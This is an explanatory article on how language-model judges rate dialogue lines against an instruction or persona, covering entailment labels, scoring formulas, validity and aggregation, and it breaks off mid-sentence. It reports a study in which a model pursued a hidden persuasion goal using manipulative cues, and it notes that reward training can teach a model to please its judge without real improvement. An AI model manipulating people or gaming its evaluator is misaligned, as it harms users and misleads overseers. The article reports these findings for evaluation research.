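# Using a language model to rate whether dialogue utterances reflect an instruction, and how such ratings are validated

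## What does it mean to rate a line of dialogue against an instruction?

A researcher gives a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, one line from a conversation and a written description of a behaviour, and asks whether the line matches the description. The researcher repeats this for every line and uses the share that match as a measure of a quality such as empathy, manipulation or how well a simulated person stays in character.

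An invented example will help. Suppose a town is deciding whether to close Mill Street to cars. A researcher tells one speaker at a public meeting, who could be a person or a chatbot, to be sceptical of the plan. Over the course of the meeting the speaker says five things:

1. "I doubt this will cut traffic. The cars will just move to Bridge Road."
2. "I love this plan. We should start tomorrow."
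3. "Is the next meeting at six or at seven?"
4. "The shopkeepers doubt they'll keep their customers, but I think they're wrong."
5. "Oh, brilliant. The last road closure only gave us four years of traffic jams."

Each of these is an utterance, or line, which is one speaker's turn in a conversation. The construct is the property the study is meant to measure, here scepticism about the plan. A reader has to infer it from words such as "I doubt". The LLM judge is the model that rates each line, and the construct prompt is the written description it rates the line against.

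The construct prompt can differ from the construct it is meant to measure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason. Its judge checks for eight cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. A chatbot could manipulate someone with a carefully chosen, misleading statistic without using any of these cues.

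Many researchers write down much less than that. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, found 50 measurement tasks in 27 papers from eight leading journals, most of which involved labelling text. In 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase and never defined it. In one prompt, they asked only whether a post was "offensive". If the Mill Street researcher wrote only "sceptical", the judge would have to decide whether grumbling about the cost counts.

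### Entailment, neutral and contradiction

A text can support a statement (entailment), leave it open (neutral) or conflict with it (contradiction). These relations apply only to statements that could be true or false. "Be sceptical" is an instruction, so the researcher has to reword it as a statement, such as "This line expresses scepticism about closing Mill Street."

The line about Bridge Road entails that statement, and "I love this plan" contradicts it. The question about meeting times is neutral, since a sceptic and a supporter would both need to know the times. The line about the shopkeepers contradicts the statement because, although it contains the word "doubt", the doubt is the shopkeepers' and the speaker rejects it. The last line praises the plan if you take "brilliant" literally, but most listeners would hear the sarcasm, and then it entails the statement.

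So two of the five lines support the description. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, write this kind of score as an average:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of lines, $P$ is the description, $r_t$ is the line at turn $t$, and $J$ is 1 if the judge passes the line and 0 if it doesn't. For the Mill Street speaker, the score is 2/5, or 0.4. If the judge instead passes every line that doesn't contradict the description, the meeting-time question passes too and the score rises to 0.6.

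### Where the method comes from

*A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) traces the three labels to FraCaS, a set of about 350 examples that linguists wrote in the mid-1990s to test whether software could draw inferences from text. The answers were yes, no and don't know. A series of contests called Recognizing Textual Entailment followed in the 2000s. Its organisers defined a text as entailing a statement if a typical person would infer the statement from it (*Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, 2019). The contests began with two labels, and *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) dates the three-label version to 2008.

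This is a looser idea than entailment in logic. Poliak notes that the guidelines for the first contest allowed inferences that were very probable but not certain. Dialogue rating depends on that looseness, because saying "I doubt this will cut traffic" doesn't prove that the speaker has doubts. The speaker might be joking or playing devil's advocate.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced a much larger dataset for this task, with about 570,000 labelled pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the examples were, in that order, animals being outdoors, puppies chasing a stick and pets sitting on a couch.

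Two findings from Bowman and colleagues carry over to dialogue. First, when other workers relabelled a sample of the pairs, they agreed least about the neutral label. On Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, neutral scored 0.60, entailment 0.72 and contradiction 0.77. Second, whether two sentences contradict each other depends on what they refer to. "A boat sank in the Pacific" contradicts "a boat sank in the Atlantic" only if both sentences refer to the same boat. Similarly, "I love this plan" contradicts the description only if "this plan" means Mill Street and not another agenda item. Other researchers later built inference models specifically for dialogue.

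*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the LLM judge its name and was the first systematic study of the approach. Zheng and colleagues credited an earlier blog post of their own and several other groups who were trying the same thing. In their main test, a model chose the better of two chatbot answers to the same question. GPT-4's choices matched human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. Because the test was about which answer people prefer, it doesn't show how well a model can spot scepticism.

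### What the ratings are for

One common use is checking whether a simulated person stays in role. Abdulhai and colleagues had models play therapy patients, students and chat partners, partly because a model playing a depressed patient tends to seem less depressed after a few turns. In one conversation, a model playing a man described as having grown up in Wisconsin said he came from the Pacific Northwest, and the judge marked the line as contradicting the description. The judge in *Echoing* (2025) looked for agents that had dropped their role and begun to talk like their conversation partner, but it gave one label to each conversation instead of rating each line.

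Researchers also use ratings to check that an experimental instruction took effect. If half the speakers at the meeting get the sceptical instruction but sound no more sceptical than the others, the experiment hasn't tested the effect of scepticism.

A third use is to measure how often a model shows some behaviour. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) used three judge models to check 4,800 messages from each of four chatbots for 13 human-like behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings or a body. Each judge rated every message three times for each behaviour, which produced 561,600 ratings per chatbot. For most of the behaviours, more than half of the first detections came after the opening turn, so a study that rated only the first reply would have missed them.

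Finally, the rating can serve as a training reward, a number that training pushes the model to increase. Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded a model for lines that their judge found consistent with its role. The consistency score rose by 58.5% in open conversation, 37.6% when the model played patients and 20.6% when it played students. Since the same judge supplied both the reward and the score, some of that gain could come from the model learning to write lines that the judge rates highly but that aren't more consistent. People who rated ten of the new dialogues also found them more consistent, which is some evidence of a real improvement, though from a small sample.

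### Three claims that a rating might support

Suppose the judge passes the line about Bridge Road. There are three things a researcher might go on to claim:

- The line fits the description.
- The speaker followed the instruction, that is, said the line because of it.
- The speaker has the trait, and would be sceptical of the plan without anyone asking.

Each needs more evidence than the one before. The judge sees a line and a description, so its rating bears directly only on whether the line fits. To show that the speaker followed the instruction, you need to know what the speaker would have said without it. To show that the speaker has the trait, you need to see how they behave in other situations, once the instruction is gone. (The claims aren't nested. A lifelong sceptic who never read the instruction has the trait and didn't follow anything.)

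Ibrahim and colleagues say they study how users perceive chatbots, regardless of what is going on inside the chatbots. A chatbot that talks about its childhood fits the description of a human-like speaker, but they don't claim that it had a childhood.

The wording of the construct prompt can blur the difference between rating a line and rating its speaker. A judge given "This line expresses scepticism" only has to rate how well the line fits that description, but with "The speaker is sceptical" it has to infer a trait from one line, and it will usually give an answer.

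#### Fitting without following

A second person at the meeting might have been given no instruction but live on Bridge Road and be worried about the cars. She might say, word for word, "I doubt this will cut traffic. The cars will just move to Bridge Road." The judge gets the same line and the same description for both speakers, so it has no basis for rating them differently. However good the judge is, its rating can't show which of them was following an instruction.

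Comparing rates between conditions can help. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model the hidden goal of talking people into or out of supporting a public policy. When they also told it to use manipulative cues, the judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of its responses. When they gave it the goal without this instruction, the judge still found cues in 8.8%.

If roughly 8.8% of the model's responses would have been flagged without the instruction, then about 29% of the flagged responses in the first condition would have occurred anyway, and the instruction accounts for the rest. I'd treat the 29% as rough, because the conditions differed in more than one way.

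The prompt behind the 8.8% figure also told the model not to deceive people or make up misinformation, which may have lowered that rate. Both groups had the hidden goal, so neither was free of instructions.

A speaker can also follow the instruction and still produce lines that don't reflect it. Someone playing a sceptic has to know when the next meeting is, so asking whether it's at six or seven doesn't suggest they are disobeying.

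#### Following without having the trait

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether a persona changes a model's behaviour as well as its self-description. They prompted models to be agreeable and gave them a personality questionnaire, and the answers became more agreeable (p < .001). They then had the models answer moral dilemmas and checked whether they changed their answers to match a user who disagreed. The agreeable persona had no detectable effect (p = 0.67). Questionnaire answers aren't lines of dialogue, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, but the result is direct evidence that a model's words can fit a description without the expected change in its behaviour.

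People are bad at keeping this distinction in mind. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave students a short exam essay for or against Castro's Cuba and asked what the writer really believed, on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for). When the writer had chosen a side freely, the average guesses were 59.62 for the pro-Castro essay and 17.38 for the anti-Castro one. When the exam question had dictated the side, the averages were 44.10 and 22.87. Knowing about the assignment only halved the gap, from about 42 points to 21, even though an assigned essay should be weak evidence of its writer's beliefs. The groups were small, with 10 and 15 readers in the two assigned conditions, but the effect has held up. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a successful 2018 replication of a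 later study of the same bias.

The bias may be stronger when the speaker is a machine. Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, showed 231 people a one-minute speech about medical marijuana by either a person or a humanoid robot. Some viewers were told that the speaker had been assigned a side. When that side was opposition to legalisation, the unpopular view, they rated the human's real attitude at 4.00 on a seven-point scale, the midpoint, and the robot's at 2.48, well towards opposition. A scripted robot isn't a chatbot, but a reader who sees that a model scored 0.9 for scepticism could easily make the same mistake and conclude that the model is a sceptic.

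### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or parallel ratings of the same text agree. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports treating the ratings as a measure of the intended construct. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), random errors, which change from one run to the next, reduce reliability, while systematic errors, which push the ratings the same way every time, reduce validity. The paper also says that research on LLM judges has mostly examined reliability and paid less attention to validity, which requires several kinds of evidence.

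A measurement can be very reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a gym uses a bathroom scale to measure body fat. The scale is reliable because members who step on it twice get the same number both times. But it ranks a muscular weightlifter as fatter than a small person who never exercises, and weighing everyone ten more times won't correct that error.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as a judge, often changed its verdict when they swapped the order of two similar answers. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the share of consistent verdicts from 65.0% to 77.5%. They warned that higher consistency might not mean higher accuracy, and that the examples could introduce new biases.

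An even simpler instrument is a rule that passes any line containing the word "doubt". It gives the Mill Street speaker's lines the same ratings every time. It correctly passes the line about Bridge Road, but wrongly passes the one about the shopkeepers and wrongly fails the sarcastic one. These two mistakes cancel out, so the score is 2/5, the same as a careful reader would give. A researcher who checked only that the score was stable, or that the total was right, would not notice that the rule had rated two of the five lines wrongly.

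## How does a language model produce the rating?

An LLM judge produces text, so a researcher needs a procedure to get a score from it. The researcher splits the conversation into utterances, decides how much of it to show the judge, writes the construct prompt, asks for a reason and a label, extracts the label from the reply, combines repeated ratings, and averages over the utterances. Changing any of these steps can change a conversation's score.

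In a sample conversation from Ibrahim and colleagues' study of human-like chatbots, a user says that parties make them anxious and asks how the chatbot deals with uncomfortable situations. The chatbot sympathises, recommends deep breaths and arriving early, and adds that if things get overwhelming, "I'll step outside for a few minutes to regroup." The judges look for 13 behaviours, one of which is physical movement, meaning the actions by which a body explores and affects its surroundings. They have to decide whether the chatbot claims to do this.

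### Splitting the conversation

Ibrahim and colleagues could treat each message in a typed chat as one utterance, but speech is harder to divide. *From Conversation to Automation* (2025), which used language models to label what therapists say, defines an utterance as continuous speech by one person with silence from that person before or after. Applying this definition requires choosing how long the silence must be. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), Kim, Cho and colleagues recorded voice models talking to each other, and their software joined two stretches of speech if the gap between them was at most 0.32 seconds. Under a rule like this, a speaker who hesitates a lot produces more utterances than one who talks smoothly.

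Some tools don't divide text by turn. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (Matveyenko, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests Muse, a system that labels interviews and other documents in pieces of about 80 words.

How the dialogue is split determines what counts as one unit in the final average. If the Mill Street researcher rated sentences instead of turns, the speaker's five turns would become eight units, and "Oh, brilliant" would look like praise on its own. If the units are long, a speaker who defends the closure for two minutes and adds one doubt at the end gets a single label for all of it.

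### Choosing the context

If someone at the meeting says that the closure will ruin the shops and the speaker answers "Exactly," the answer is sceptical of the closure, although the word is neutral on its own.

Researchers give judges very different amounts of context. Ibrahim and colleagues showed the judge only the user's latest message and the chatbot's reply. *From Conversation to Automation* compared giving the judge no context with giving it the two previous utterances. In *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025), which labelled students' messages to ChatGPT, the judge got the whole conversation up to the message being labelled. Kim and colleagues gave their judge the full transcript because they wanted one label per speaker for the whole conversation.

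Giving the judge more context costs more, since the judge processes it again for every line. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a judge labelled whether people using coding assistants pushed back, and it received the full session up to each message. This was so expensive that the researchers chose their second-best model, which was much cheaper. Context can also lead the judge to rate a line partly by what surrounds it. If a speaker has just said four sceptical things, the judge might rate a question about when the next meeting starts as sceptical too.

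*LLM-Assisted Automated Deductive Coding of Dialogue Data* (2025) instead had GPT-4o rewrite each line so that it could be understood without the surrounding dialogue. "Exactly" might become "Exactly, the closure will ruin the shops." The judge then rates GPT-4o's version, so if GPT-4o misses the sarcasm in "Oh, brilliant" and rewrites it as praise, the judge has little chance of correcting the mistake.

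### Writing the construct prompt

One message can show several behaviours, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked each behaviour with a separate prompt. They gave the judge the behaviour's definition and asked whether the chatbot claims to personally have it. For empathy and other ways of building a relationship, they asked whether the chatbot demonstrates the behaviour towards the user. They also told the judge to count only statements about the chatbot itself. "I'll step outside" therefore counts as a claim of physical movement, but the advice to arrive early doesn't, because the user would be the one arriving.

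The prompt tells the judge to take statements at face value and not to infer anything beyond what is explicit. Without this instruction, a judge might treat the phrase as a figure of speech because a chatbot can't step outside. The instruction suits the study, which is about what chatbots appear to claim. It would be a bad instruction for the Mill Street meeting, where a judge that took "Oh, brilliant" at face value would record a sceptic as a supporter.

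The rule is also hard to apply consistently, because under the same prompt the judge must count statements that imply a trait. A chatbot that mentions going to the park with its sisters implies that it can walk but doesn't explicitly say so.

The prompt includes only examples of messages that don't show the behaviour. In pilot tests, Ibrahim and colleagues found that using only these negative examples made the judges' flags more precise, while including both positive and negative examples led the judges to flag more messages wrongly. However, using only negative examples probably makes the judges miss some real cases.

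Showing the judge a list of labels and asking which ones apply sometimes works better than asking about one behaviour at a time. Matveyenko and colleagues compared the two methods and found that using a list gave closer agreement with human coders when it had about six labels or fewer, and worse agreement when it had ten or more. The list helped most when the labels were mutually exclusive. In one dataset, human coders had marked every tweet as for, against or neutral on Catalan independence, but a judge shown only one label at a time wasn't told that exactly one applied. Entailment, neutral and contradiction are also mutually exclusive, and a judge that answers a separate yes/no question about each could say yes to two of them.

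### Asking for a reason and extracting the label

The judges in the chatbot study write a short explanation, then a semicolon, then "Yes" or "No". A language model writes from left to right, and each new word depends on the words before it. With this order, the label can draw on the explanation, which could only justify the label if it came second.

The measured benefit of asking for a reason before the score is small. When Matveyenko and colleagues had GPT-4o give a one-sentence reason before a score from 1 to 10, its agreement with human coders rose from 0.508 to 0.545 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the gain could be noise. Asking for a reason may matter even less for newer models that reason before they answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten such models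 check answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers. Reducing the amount of reasoning didn't make the models less accurate.

An explanation is still useful for finding mistakes. If a judge outputs "no" for the party message with the explanation that "chatbots have no bodies", the researcher can see that the judge did not follow the instruction about face value.

A program then has to find the label in the model's reply. With the format above, it can take whatever follows the last semicolon, but it needs a rule for replies such as "Yes, partly". Other studies ask for JSON, a structured format that programs read easily, but some smaller models didn't reliably return the right format when Matveyenko and colleagues put more than four excerpts in one prompt. A researcher who discards unreadable replies should check which lines they came from, because if most came from ambiguous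 lines, the score describes mainly the easy ones.

### Combining the ratings

Ibrahim and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo as judges, and asked each one three times. Suppose the answers for physical movement in the party message were as follows (the votes are invented):

| Judge | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
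| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | No | No | Yes | No |

The study takes each judge's most common answer, called the mode, then decides the final label by majority vote of the three modes. Here the modes are yes, yes and no, so the label is that physical movement is present.

Voting in two stages can produce a different label from a majority vote over all nine answers. If Gemini and Claude had each output "yes" twice and GPT-4 Turbo had never output "yes", the label would still be "present", with only four yes answers out of nine. The two-stage rule prevents one very consistent judge from outweighing two less consistent ones, but the label doesn't show how close the vote was.

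Each message needs 117 ratings because three judges rate it three times on each of 13 behaviours. Each judge nearly always gave the same answer all three times, so Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that one answer per judge may be enough in future, which would cut the number to 39. The judges were consistent partly because most behaviours were absent from most messages, so "no" was usually an easy answer.

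Asking the same model again can't correct a consistent tendency to rate too high, but adding different models can. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that each of their models tended to rate either too high or too low, and did so in the same direction for both sentiment and toxicity. Averaging the scores of three different models brought the results 35% closer to human ratings for toxicity and 37% closer for sentiment. This works only if the models' errors differ, because if all three rate too high, their average will also be too high.

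*UQLM* (2025), a software package for checking model outputs, can combine the ratings of several judges by taking their average, median or minimum. With the minimum, a line fails if any judge answers "no".

Finally, Ibrahim and colleagues calculated the share of each chatbot's messages that showed each behaviour and reported these shares separately. If they had averaged the shares into one score for human-likeness, common behaviours such as affirming the user's feelings could have hidden a difference in rare ones, such as claiming to have a body.

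### Splitting the instruction into conditions

Ibrahim and colleagues asked one question about each behaviour, whereas *DIALEVAL* (Basta and Kaafar, 2026) first breaks an instruction into smaller conditions. One copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet lists the conditions and sorts them into five types: content, format, style, logical and numerical. A second copy checks a reply against each condition, using rules that depend on the type. For example, if the condition is to include the value 42, "approximately 42" passes under the content rules but fails under the numerical ones.

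The score for a reply is the share of conditions that it satisfies:

$$\text{UIFS}(I, u_j) = \frac{|S_j|}{|D(I)|}$$

Here $I$ is the instruction, $u_j$ is the utterance, $D(I)$ is the set of conditions, and $S_j$ is the set of conditions that the utterance satisfies. The name stands for "utterance-level instruction following score".

In one example, the instruction is to change a sentence from the first person to the third while keeping its meaning, with a note that "you can paraphrase it or expand it" to improve the writing. The first model splits this into four conditions: change the pronouns, keep the meaning, paraphrase or expand, and improve the flow. GPT-4 changed "we" to "they" and nothing else, so it met two of the four conditions and scored 0.50.

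That score looks too low. The instruction allowed paraphrasing, but the list of conditions required it. A reader who took "you can" literally might have given GPT-4 full marks. Even if the second model applies the conditions perfectly, its rating can repeat a mistake the first model made in writing them.

#### How Basta and Kaafar tested it

They used 50 instructions from InfoBench, a dataset with expert ratings, and replies from four models to each one. Their measure of accuracy compares the share of conditions that the experts passed, $S_{\text{human}}$, with the share that the system passed, $S_{\text{DIALEVAL}}$, over $N$ replies:

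$$\text{Accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|S_{\text{human}}(i) - S_{\text{DIALEVAL}}(i)\right|$$

DIALEVAL scored 90.38%, and InfoBench's GPT-based judge scored 86.92%. The difference was larger on the hard instructions, where DIALEVAL's scores correlated at 0.65 with the human scores, compared with 0.26 for the InfoBench judge. But on replies from GPT-3.5, the InfoBench judge was more accurate on both easy and hard instructions.

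The experts and DIALEVAL used different lists of conditions, so Basta and Kaafar could compare only the totals. "Accuracy" here is therefore based on those totals, not on the share of labels that were right. If the experts passed the first two of four conditions for a reply and the system passed two different ones, the accuracy for that reply would be 100%.

The InfoBench replies were also single answers, not conversations. Basta and Kaafar rated 80 simulated phone calls between scammers and potential victims by averaging the score over all the turns in a call. They had no human ratings of these calls. Their main evidence for the scores was that they ranked the models in an order consistent with general benchmarks, which is weak evidence that the individual ratings were right.

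Averaging ratings over a speaker's utterances can mislead. One instruction was to start the conversation by asking who was calling, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 both scored about 0.04 on it. Basta and Kaafar concluded that the models were bad at taking the initiative. But a speaker can open a conversation only once, so a model that did so as instructed and then spoke another 23 times would score 1/24, or about 0.04. For an instruction like this, researchers should check whether the model followed it at any point in the conversation.

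#### When splitting helps

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared several ways of splitting the judgement into smaller checks. The judges had to say whether a reference text supported an answer fully, partly or not at all, and some answers left out half of what the reference contained. When GPT-4.1 split the answer into claims and checked each one, it recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers as partial. All the claims were true, and the procedure didn't check for omissions. When GPT-4.1 split the reference instead and checked whether the answer covered each part, it recognised 87%. With a single overall judgement, it recognised about 47%.

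Splitting an answer into claims worked at least as well as an overall judgement for answers that repeated common misconceptions. Zhang advises that "what a judge decomposes should follow what the label measures." In a dialogue study, splitting a long line into claims could reveal one that conflicts with the speaker's persona, while splitting the persona could show which parts the speaker never expressed. However, Zhang created the incomplete answers by cutting text mechanically, so the task closely matched what splitting the reference is good at.

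Splitting an instruction into conditions fails when its meaning depends on how the parts fit together. Suppose the Mill Street researcher divides scepticism into two conditions, that the line mentions a doubt and that the doubt is about the closure. The line about the shopkeepers meets both and scores 1.0, because neither condition covers its ending, "but I think they're wrong", which makes the line unsceptical.

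*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared overall ratings with ratings split into simpler questions, on essays and on InfoBench. Splitting didn't reliably increase the judge's agreement with people, and agreement depended on how the answers were combined. Strict rules, such as counting one essay as better only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on one, tended to lower agreement. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the criteria made judges agree more with each other but not with people, so agreement between judges is a poor sign that splitting has worked.

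### Yes/no, three-way and graded answers

A yes/no answer is the easiest to count, but it doesn't distinguish neutral lines from lines that contradict the instruction. If the instruction is to be sceptical, "Is the next meeting at six or at seven?" and "I love this plan" both get a "no", although only the second is evidence against scepticism.

A three-way answer keeps neutral lines separate until the researcher has to calculate a score. The Mill Street speaker scores 0.4 if neutral lines count as failures, 0.5 if they get half credit, and 0.6 if they count as passes. Kim and colleagues asked whether each speaker had stayed in role, allowed the answers "yes", "partly" and "no", and counted "partly" as in role. Their human experts used "partly" 40% less often than the judge did, so a rule about the middle category may affect a judge's scores more than a person's.

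Middle categories can also mean different things. Kim and colleagues used "partly" for speakers who drifted out of their role, whereas a neutral line gives no evidence either way. Half credit makes some sense for a speaker who drifts, but it is hard to say what half a point of scepticism would mean for a neutral line, such as a question about meeting times.

A graded answer asks for a number, such as 1 to 10. To turn it into a label, the researcher picks a cut-off $c$ and passes every line whose score $s_t$ is at least that high:

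$$L_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_t \geq c \\ 0 & \text{if } s_t < c \end{cases}$$

Suppose a judge gives the five Mill Street lines 9, 1, 2, 4 and 7 for scepticism. With a cut-off of 7, the first and last lines pass, so the speaker's score is 0.4. With the same ratings, raising the cut-off to 8 excludes the sarcastic last line and halves the score to 0.2, while lowering it to 4 includes the line about the shopkeepers and raises the score to 0.6.

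A yes/no judge can also be thought of as having a cut-off, though it isn't visible. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) models a rating as a continuous impression that falls into one of several bands. A five-point scale has four boundaries between bands, and a yes/no question has one. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, points out that a yes/no rating hides how far an utterance is from the boundary. If the boundary is at 5, utterances at 4 and 7 get "no" and "yes", as do utterances at 3.5 and 8. Cole recommends at least three grades when the ratings serve as training rewards.

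Researchers can also get a graded score from a yes/no question by using the probabilities that the model assigns to each answer. Huynh and colleagues calculate it like this:

$$r = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\, s_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of an answer and $s_i$ is its value, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, with the rest going to other words, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Not every model makes these probabilities available.

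The rating scale can affect the scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that judges using a scale from −3 to 3 rated sentences as more toxic than people did, by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to a seven-point scale. They suspect that the judges treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. Scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 gave smaller errors than the coarser ones. However, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest agreement with people on a scale of 0 to 5, so it remains unclear which scale would suit dialogue.

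There is also no standard cut-off. Matveyenko and colleagues found that about 7 out of 10 worked best when tuning the prompt with GPT-4o, but when they compared models on more data, the best value was 8 or 9 for nearly all the models. A judge's 7 therefore shouldn't be read as "70% likely". Choosing a separate cut-off for each label raised GPT-4.1's kappa from 0.515 to 0.593. But they chose those cut-offs to maximise agreement with the human labels, so 0.593 is the best that tuning could do and may not hold for new text. A fairer test would set the cut-offs on one group of human-labelled lines and measure agreement on another.

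## When does a line count as reflecting the instruction?

To get a yes/no answer, a researcher can ask the judge either "Does this line express the instruction?" or "Does this line contradict the instruction?" A neutral line gets a "no" to both, so it counts as reflecting the instruction only under the second question.

The gap between the two scores equals the share of neutral lines:

$$C_{\text{no contradiction}} - C_{\text{expression}} = \frac{N}{T}$$

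Here $N$ is the number of neutral lines and $T$ is the total number of lines. The Mill Street speaker has one neutral line in five, so the score can be 0.4 or 0.6. If the speaker also asks five practical questions, such as whether the microphone is on, the two possible scores become 0.2 and 0.8, although the speaker is just as sceptical as before.

| Rule | Original five lines | With five more neutral lines |
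|---|---|---|
| Pass lines that express scepticism | 2/5 = 0.4 | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| Pass lines that don't contradict it | 3/5 = 0.6 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| Leave neutral lines out | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

In *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) left out sentences that gave no evidence about the trait being rated. They had models write interview answers, essays and social media posts in character, for example as an introvert. GPT-4o then rated each sentence for the trait from 1 to 5, or chose "None of the above" if the sentence gave no evidence. One sentence left out this way was "What a whirlwind few weeks it's been!" A rating of 3 instead meant that the writer came across as neither introverted nor extroverted.

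When lines are left out, the score describes only the lines that remain. In an extreme case, a speaker who makes one sceptical remark in an hour of small talk would score 1.0. The share left out also varies between models. GPT-4o's essays kept 84.2% of their sentences, while those by an older model, Davinci-002, kept only 35.0%, so comparing their scores means comparing most of what one model wrote with about a third of what the other wrote. Everyday dialogue would probably lose more lines than these essays did, because Shin and colleagues chose tasks that would bring out personality.

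The best rule depends on what the study claims. A study of how often a chatbot manipulates people should count only lines that express manipulation, but there is less reason to fail neutral lines when studying whether a character stays in role, because a character who asks the time hasn't left the role. If researchers report how many lines got each of the three labels, readers can calculate whichever score they need.

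### How earlier systems treated neutral lines

In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018), Welleck, Weston and colleagues adapted the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction to personas. They started with Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations between people playing characters, each described in a few sentences such as "I have a pet dog." Crowd workers reduced each sentence to its main fact, such as (I, have pet, dog), and software matched lines of dialogue to these facts.

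Two sentences that stated the same fact counted as entailment. Changing "short" to "tall", or three sisters to four, counted as a contradiction. Lines with no matching fact, such as "how are you today?", counted as neutral. The method produced about 310,000 training pairs.

Welleck and colleagues defined contradiction loosely, counting two lines as contradictory if the same person is unlikely to say both. "I'm a lawyer" therefore contradicts "I'm a doctor", although a few people are both. They treated entailment loosely too. In one pair, a line about music helping the speaker focus for chess tournaments entails "I like to play chess."

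One type of inference model labelled 89.96% of the human-checked test pairs correctly after training on this dialogue dataset, but only 47.03% after training on Bowman and colleagues' photo captions.

Welleck and colleagues then used an inference model to re-rank a chatbot's candidates for its next line, lowering those that contradicted the persona and leaving neutral ones alone. On one test set, the share of top choices that contradicted the persona fell from 32.5% to 8.96%.

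People also chatted with the bot and marked which of its lines were consistent with the persona and which contradicted it or an earlier line. When the bot ran without the inference model, they marked 24% of its lines as consistent and 23% as contradictory, so at least 53% were neither. The same bot would score 0.24 if lines had to express the persona and 0.77 if they only had to avoid contradictions.

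*Q²* (2021), a method for checking whether a chatbot's claims have support, made the opposite choice on the same dataset and treated neutral lines as inconsistent, because the persona or the earlier conversation should support whatever a speaker says. That makes sense when a character claims to have three sisters and the persona doesn't mention any, but it makes little sense for a line like "how are you today?", which contains no claim to support.

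#### Letting relevance decide

Peng and Shang (2024), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Global Faithfulness in Persona-driven Role-playing*, made the rule depend on what the other person has just said. If a persona statement is relevant to the question, the reply has to reflect it. If it is irrelevant, the reply only has to avoid contradicting it. For persona statement $i$, the probability that the reply passes is

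$$P_i = g_i e_i + (1 - g_i)(1 - c_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the probability that the statement is relevant, $e_i$ is the probability that it entails the reply, and $c_i$ is the probability that it contradicts the reply.

Suppose the Mill Street speaker has been instructed to be sceptical. The chair asks, "Do you support the closure?" and the speaker answers, "Is the next meeting at six or at seven?" The answer fails because the instruction is relevant to the chair's question and the answer shows no scepticism. The same answer would pass if the chair had asked whether anyone had questions about the schedule, because the instruction would not be relevant.

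A persona can have dozens of statements, most of them irrelevant to any one question, so a speaker who always gave neutral replies would still pass most of the checks. Peng and Shang therefore subtract the score that such a speaker would get, which leaves

$$\Delta = \sum_i \left[g_i e_i - (1 - g_i)c_i\right]$$

The always-neutral speaker now scores zero. Oddly, though, when a statement is relevant, the formula gives zero both for contradicting it and for avoiding the question. If the chair asks for the speaker's opinion, "I love this plan" and a question about the time both score zero, but saying "I love this plan" when nobody asked loses a point.

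#### From inference models to LLM judges

*PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2019 to 2021 that used inference models to find contradictions, and studies from 2024 and 2025 that used LLM judges. In the older approach, Welleck and colleagues compared only two sentences at a time, so their model couldn't find a conflict that depended on three. An LLM judge can read a whole page of background at once. *MoCoRP* (2025) describes several later systems that still used labels from the older approach to train chatbots to stay consistent with a persona.

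### The prompt-to-line metric

Abdulhai and colleagues chose an LLM judge because they thought that trained classifiers might miss subtle contradictions. They call their main score prompt-to-line consistency. It is the average $C$ from the first section, with

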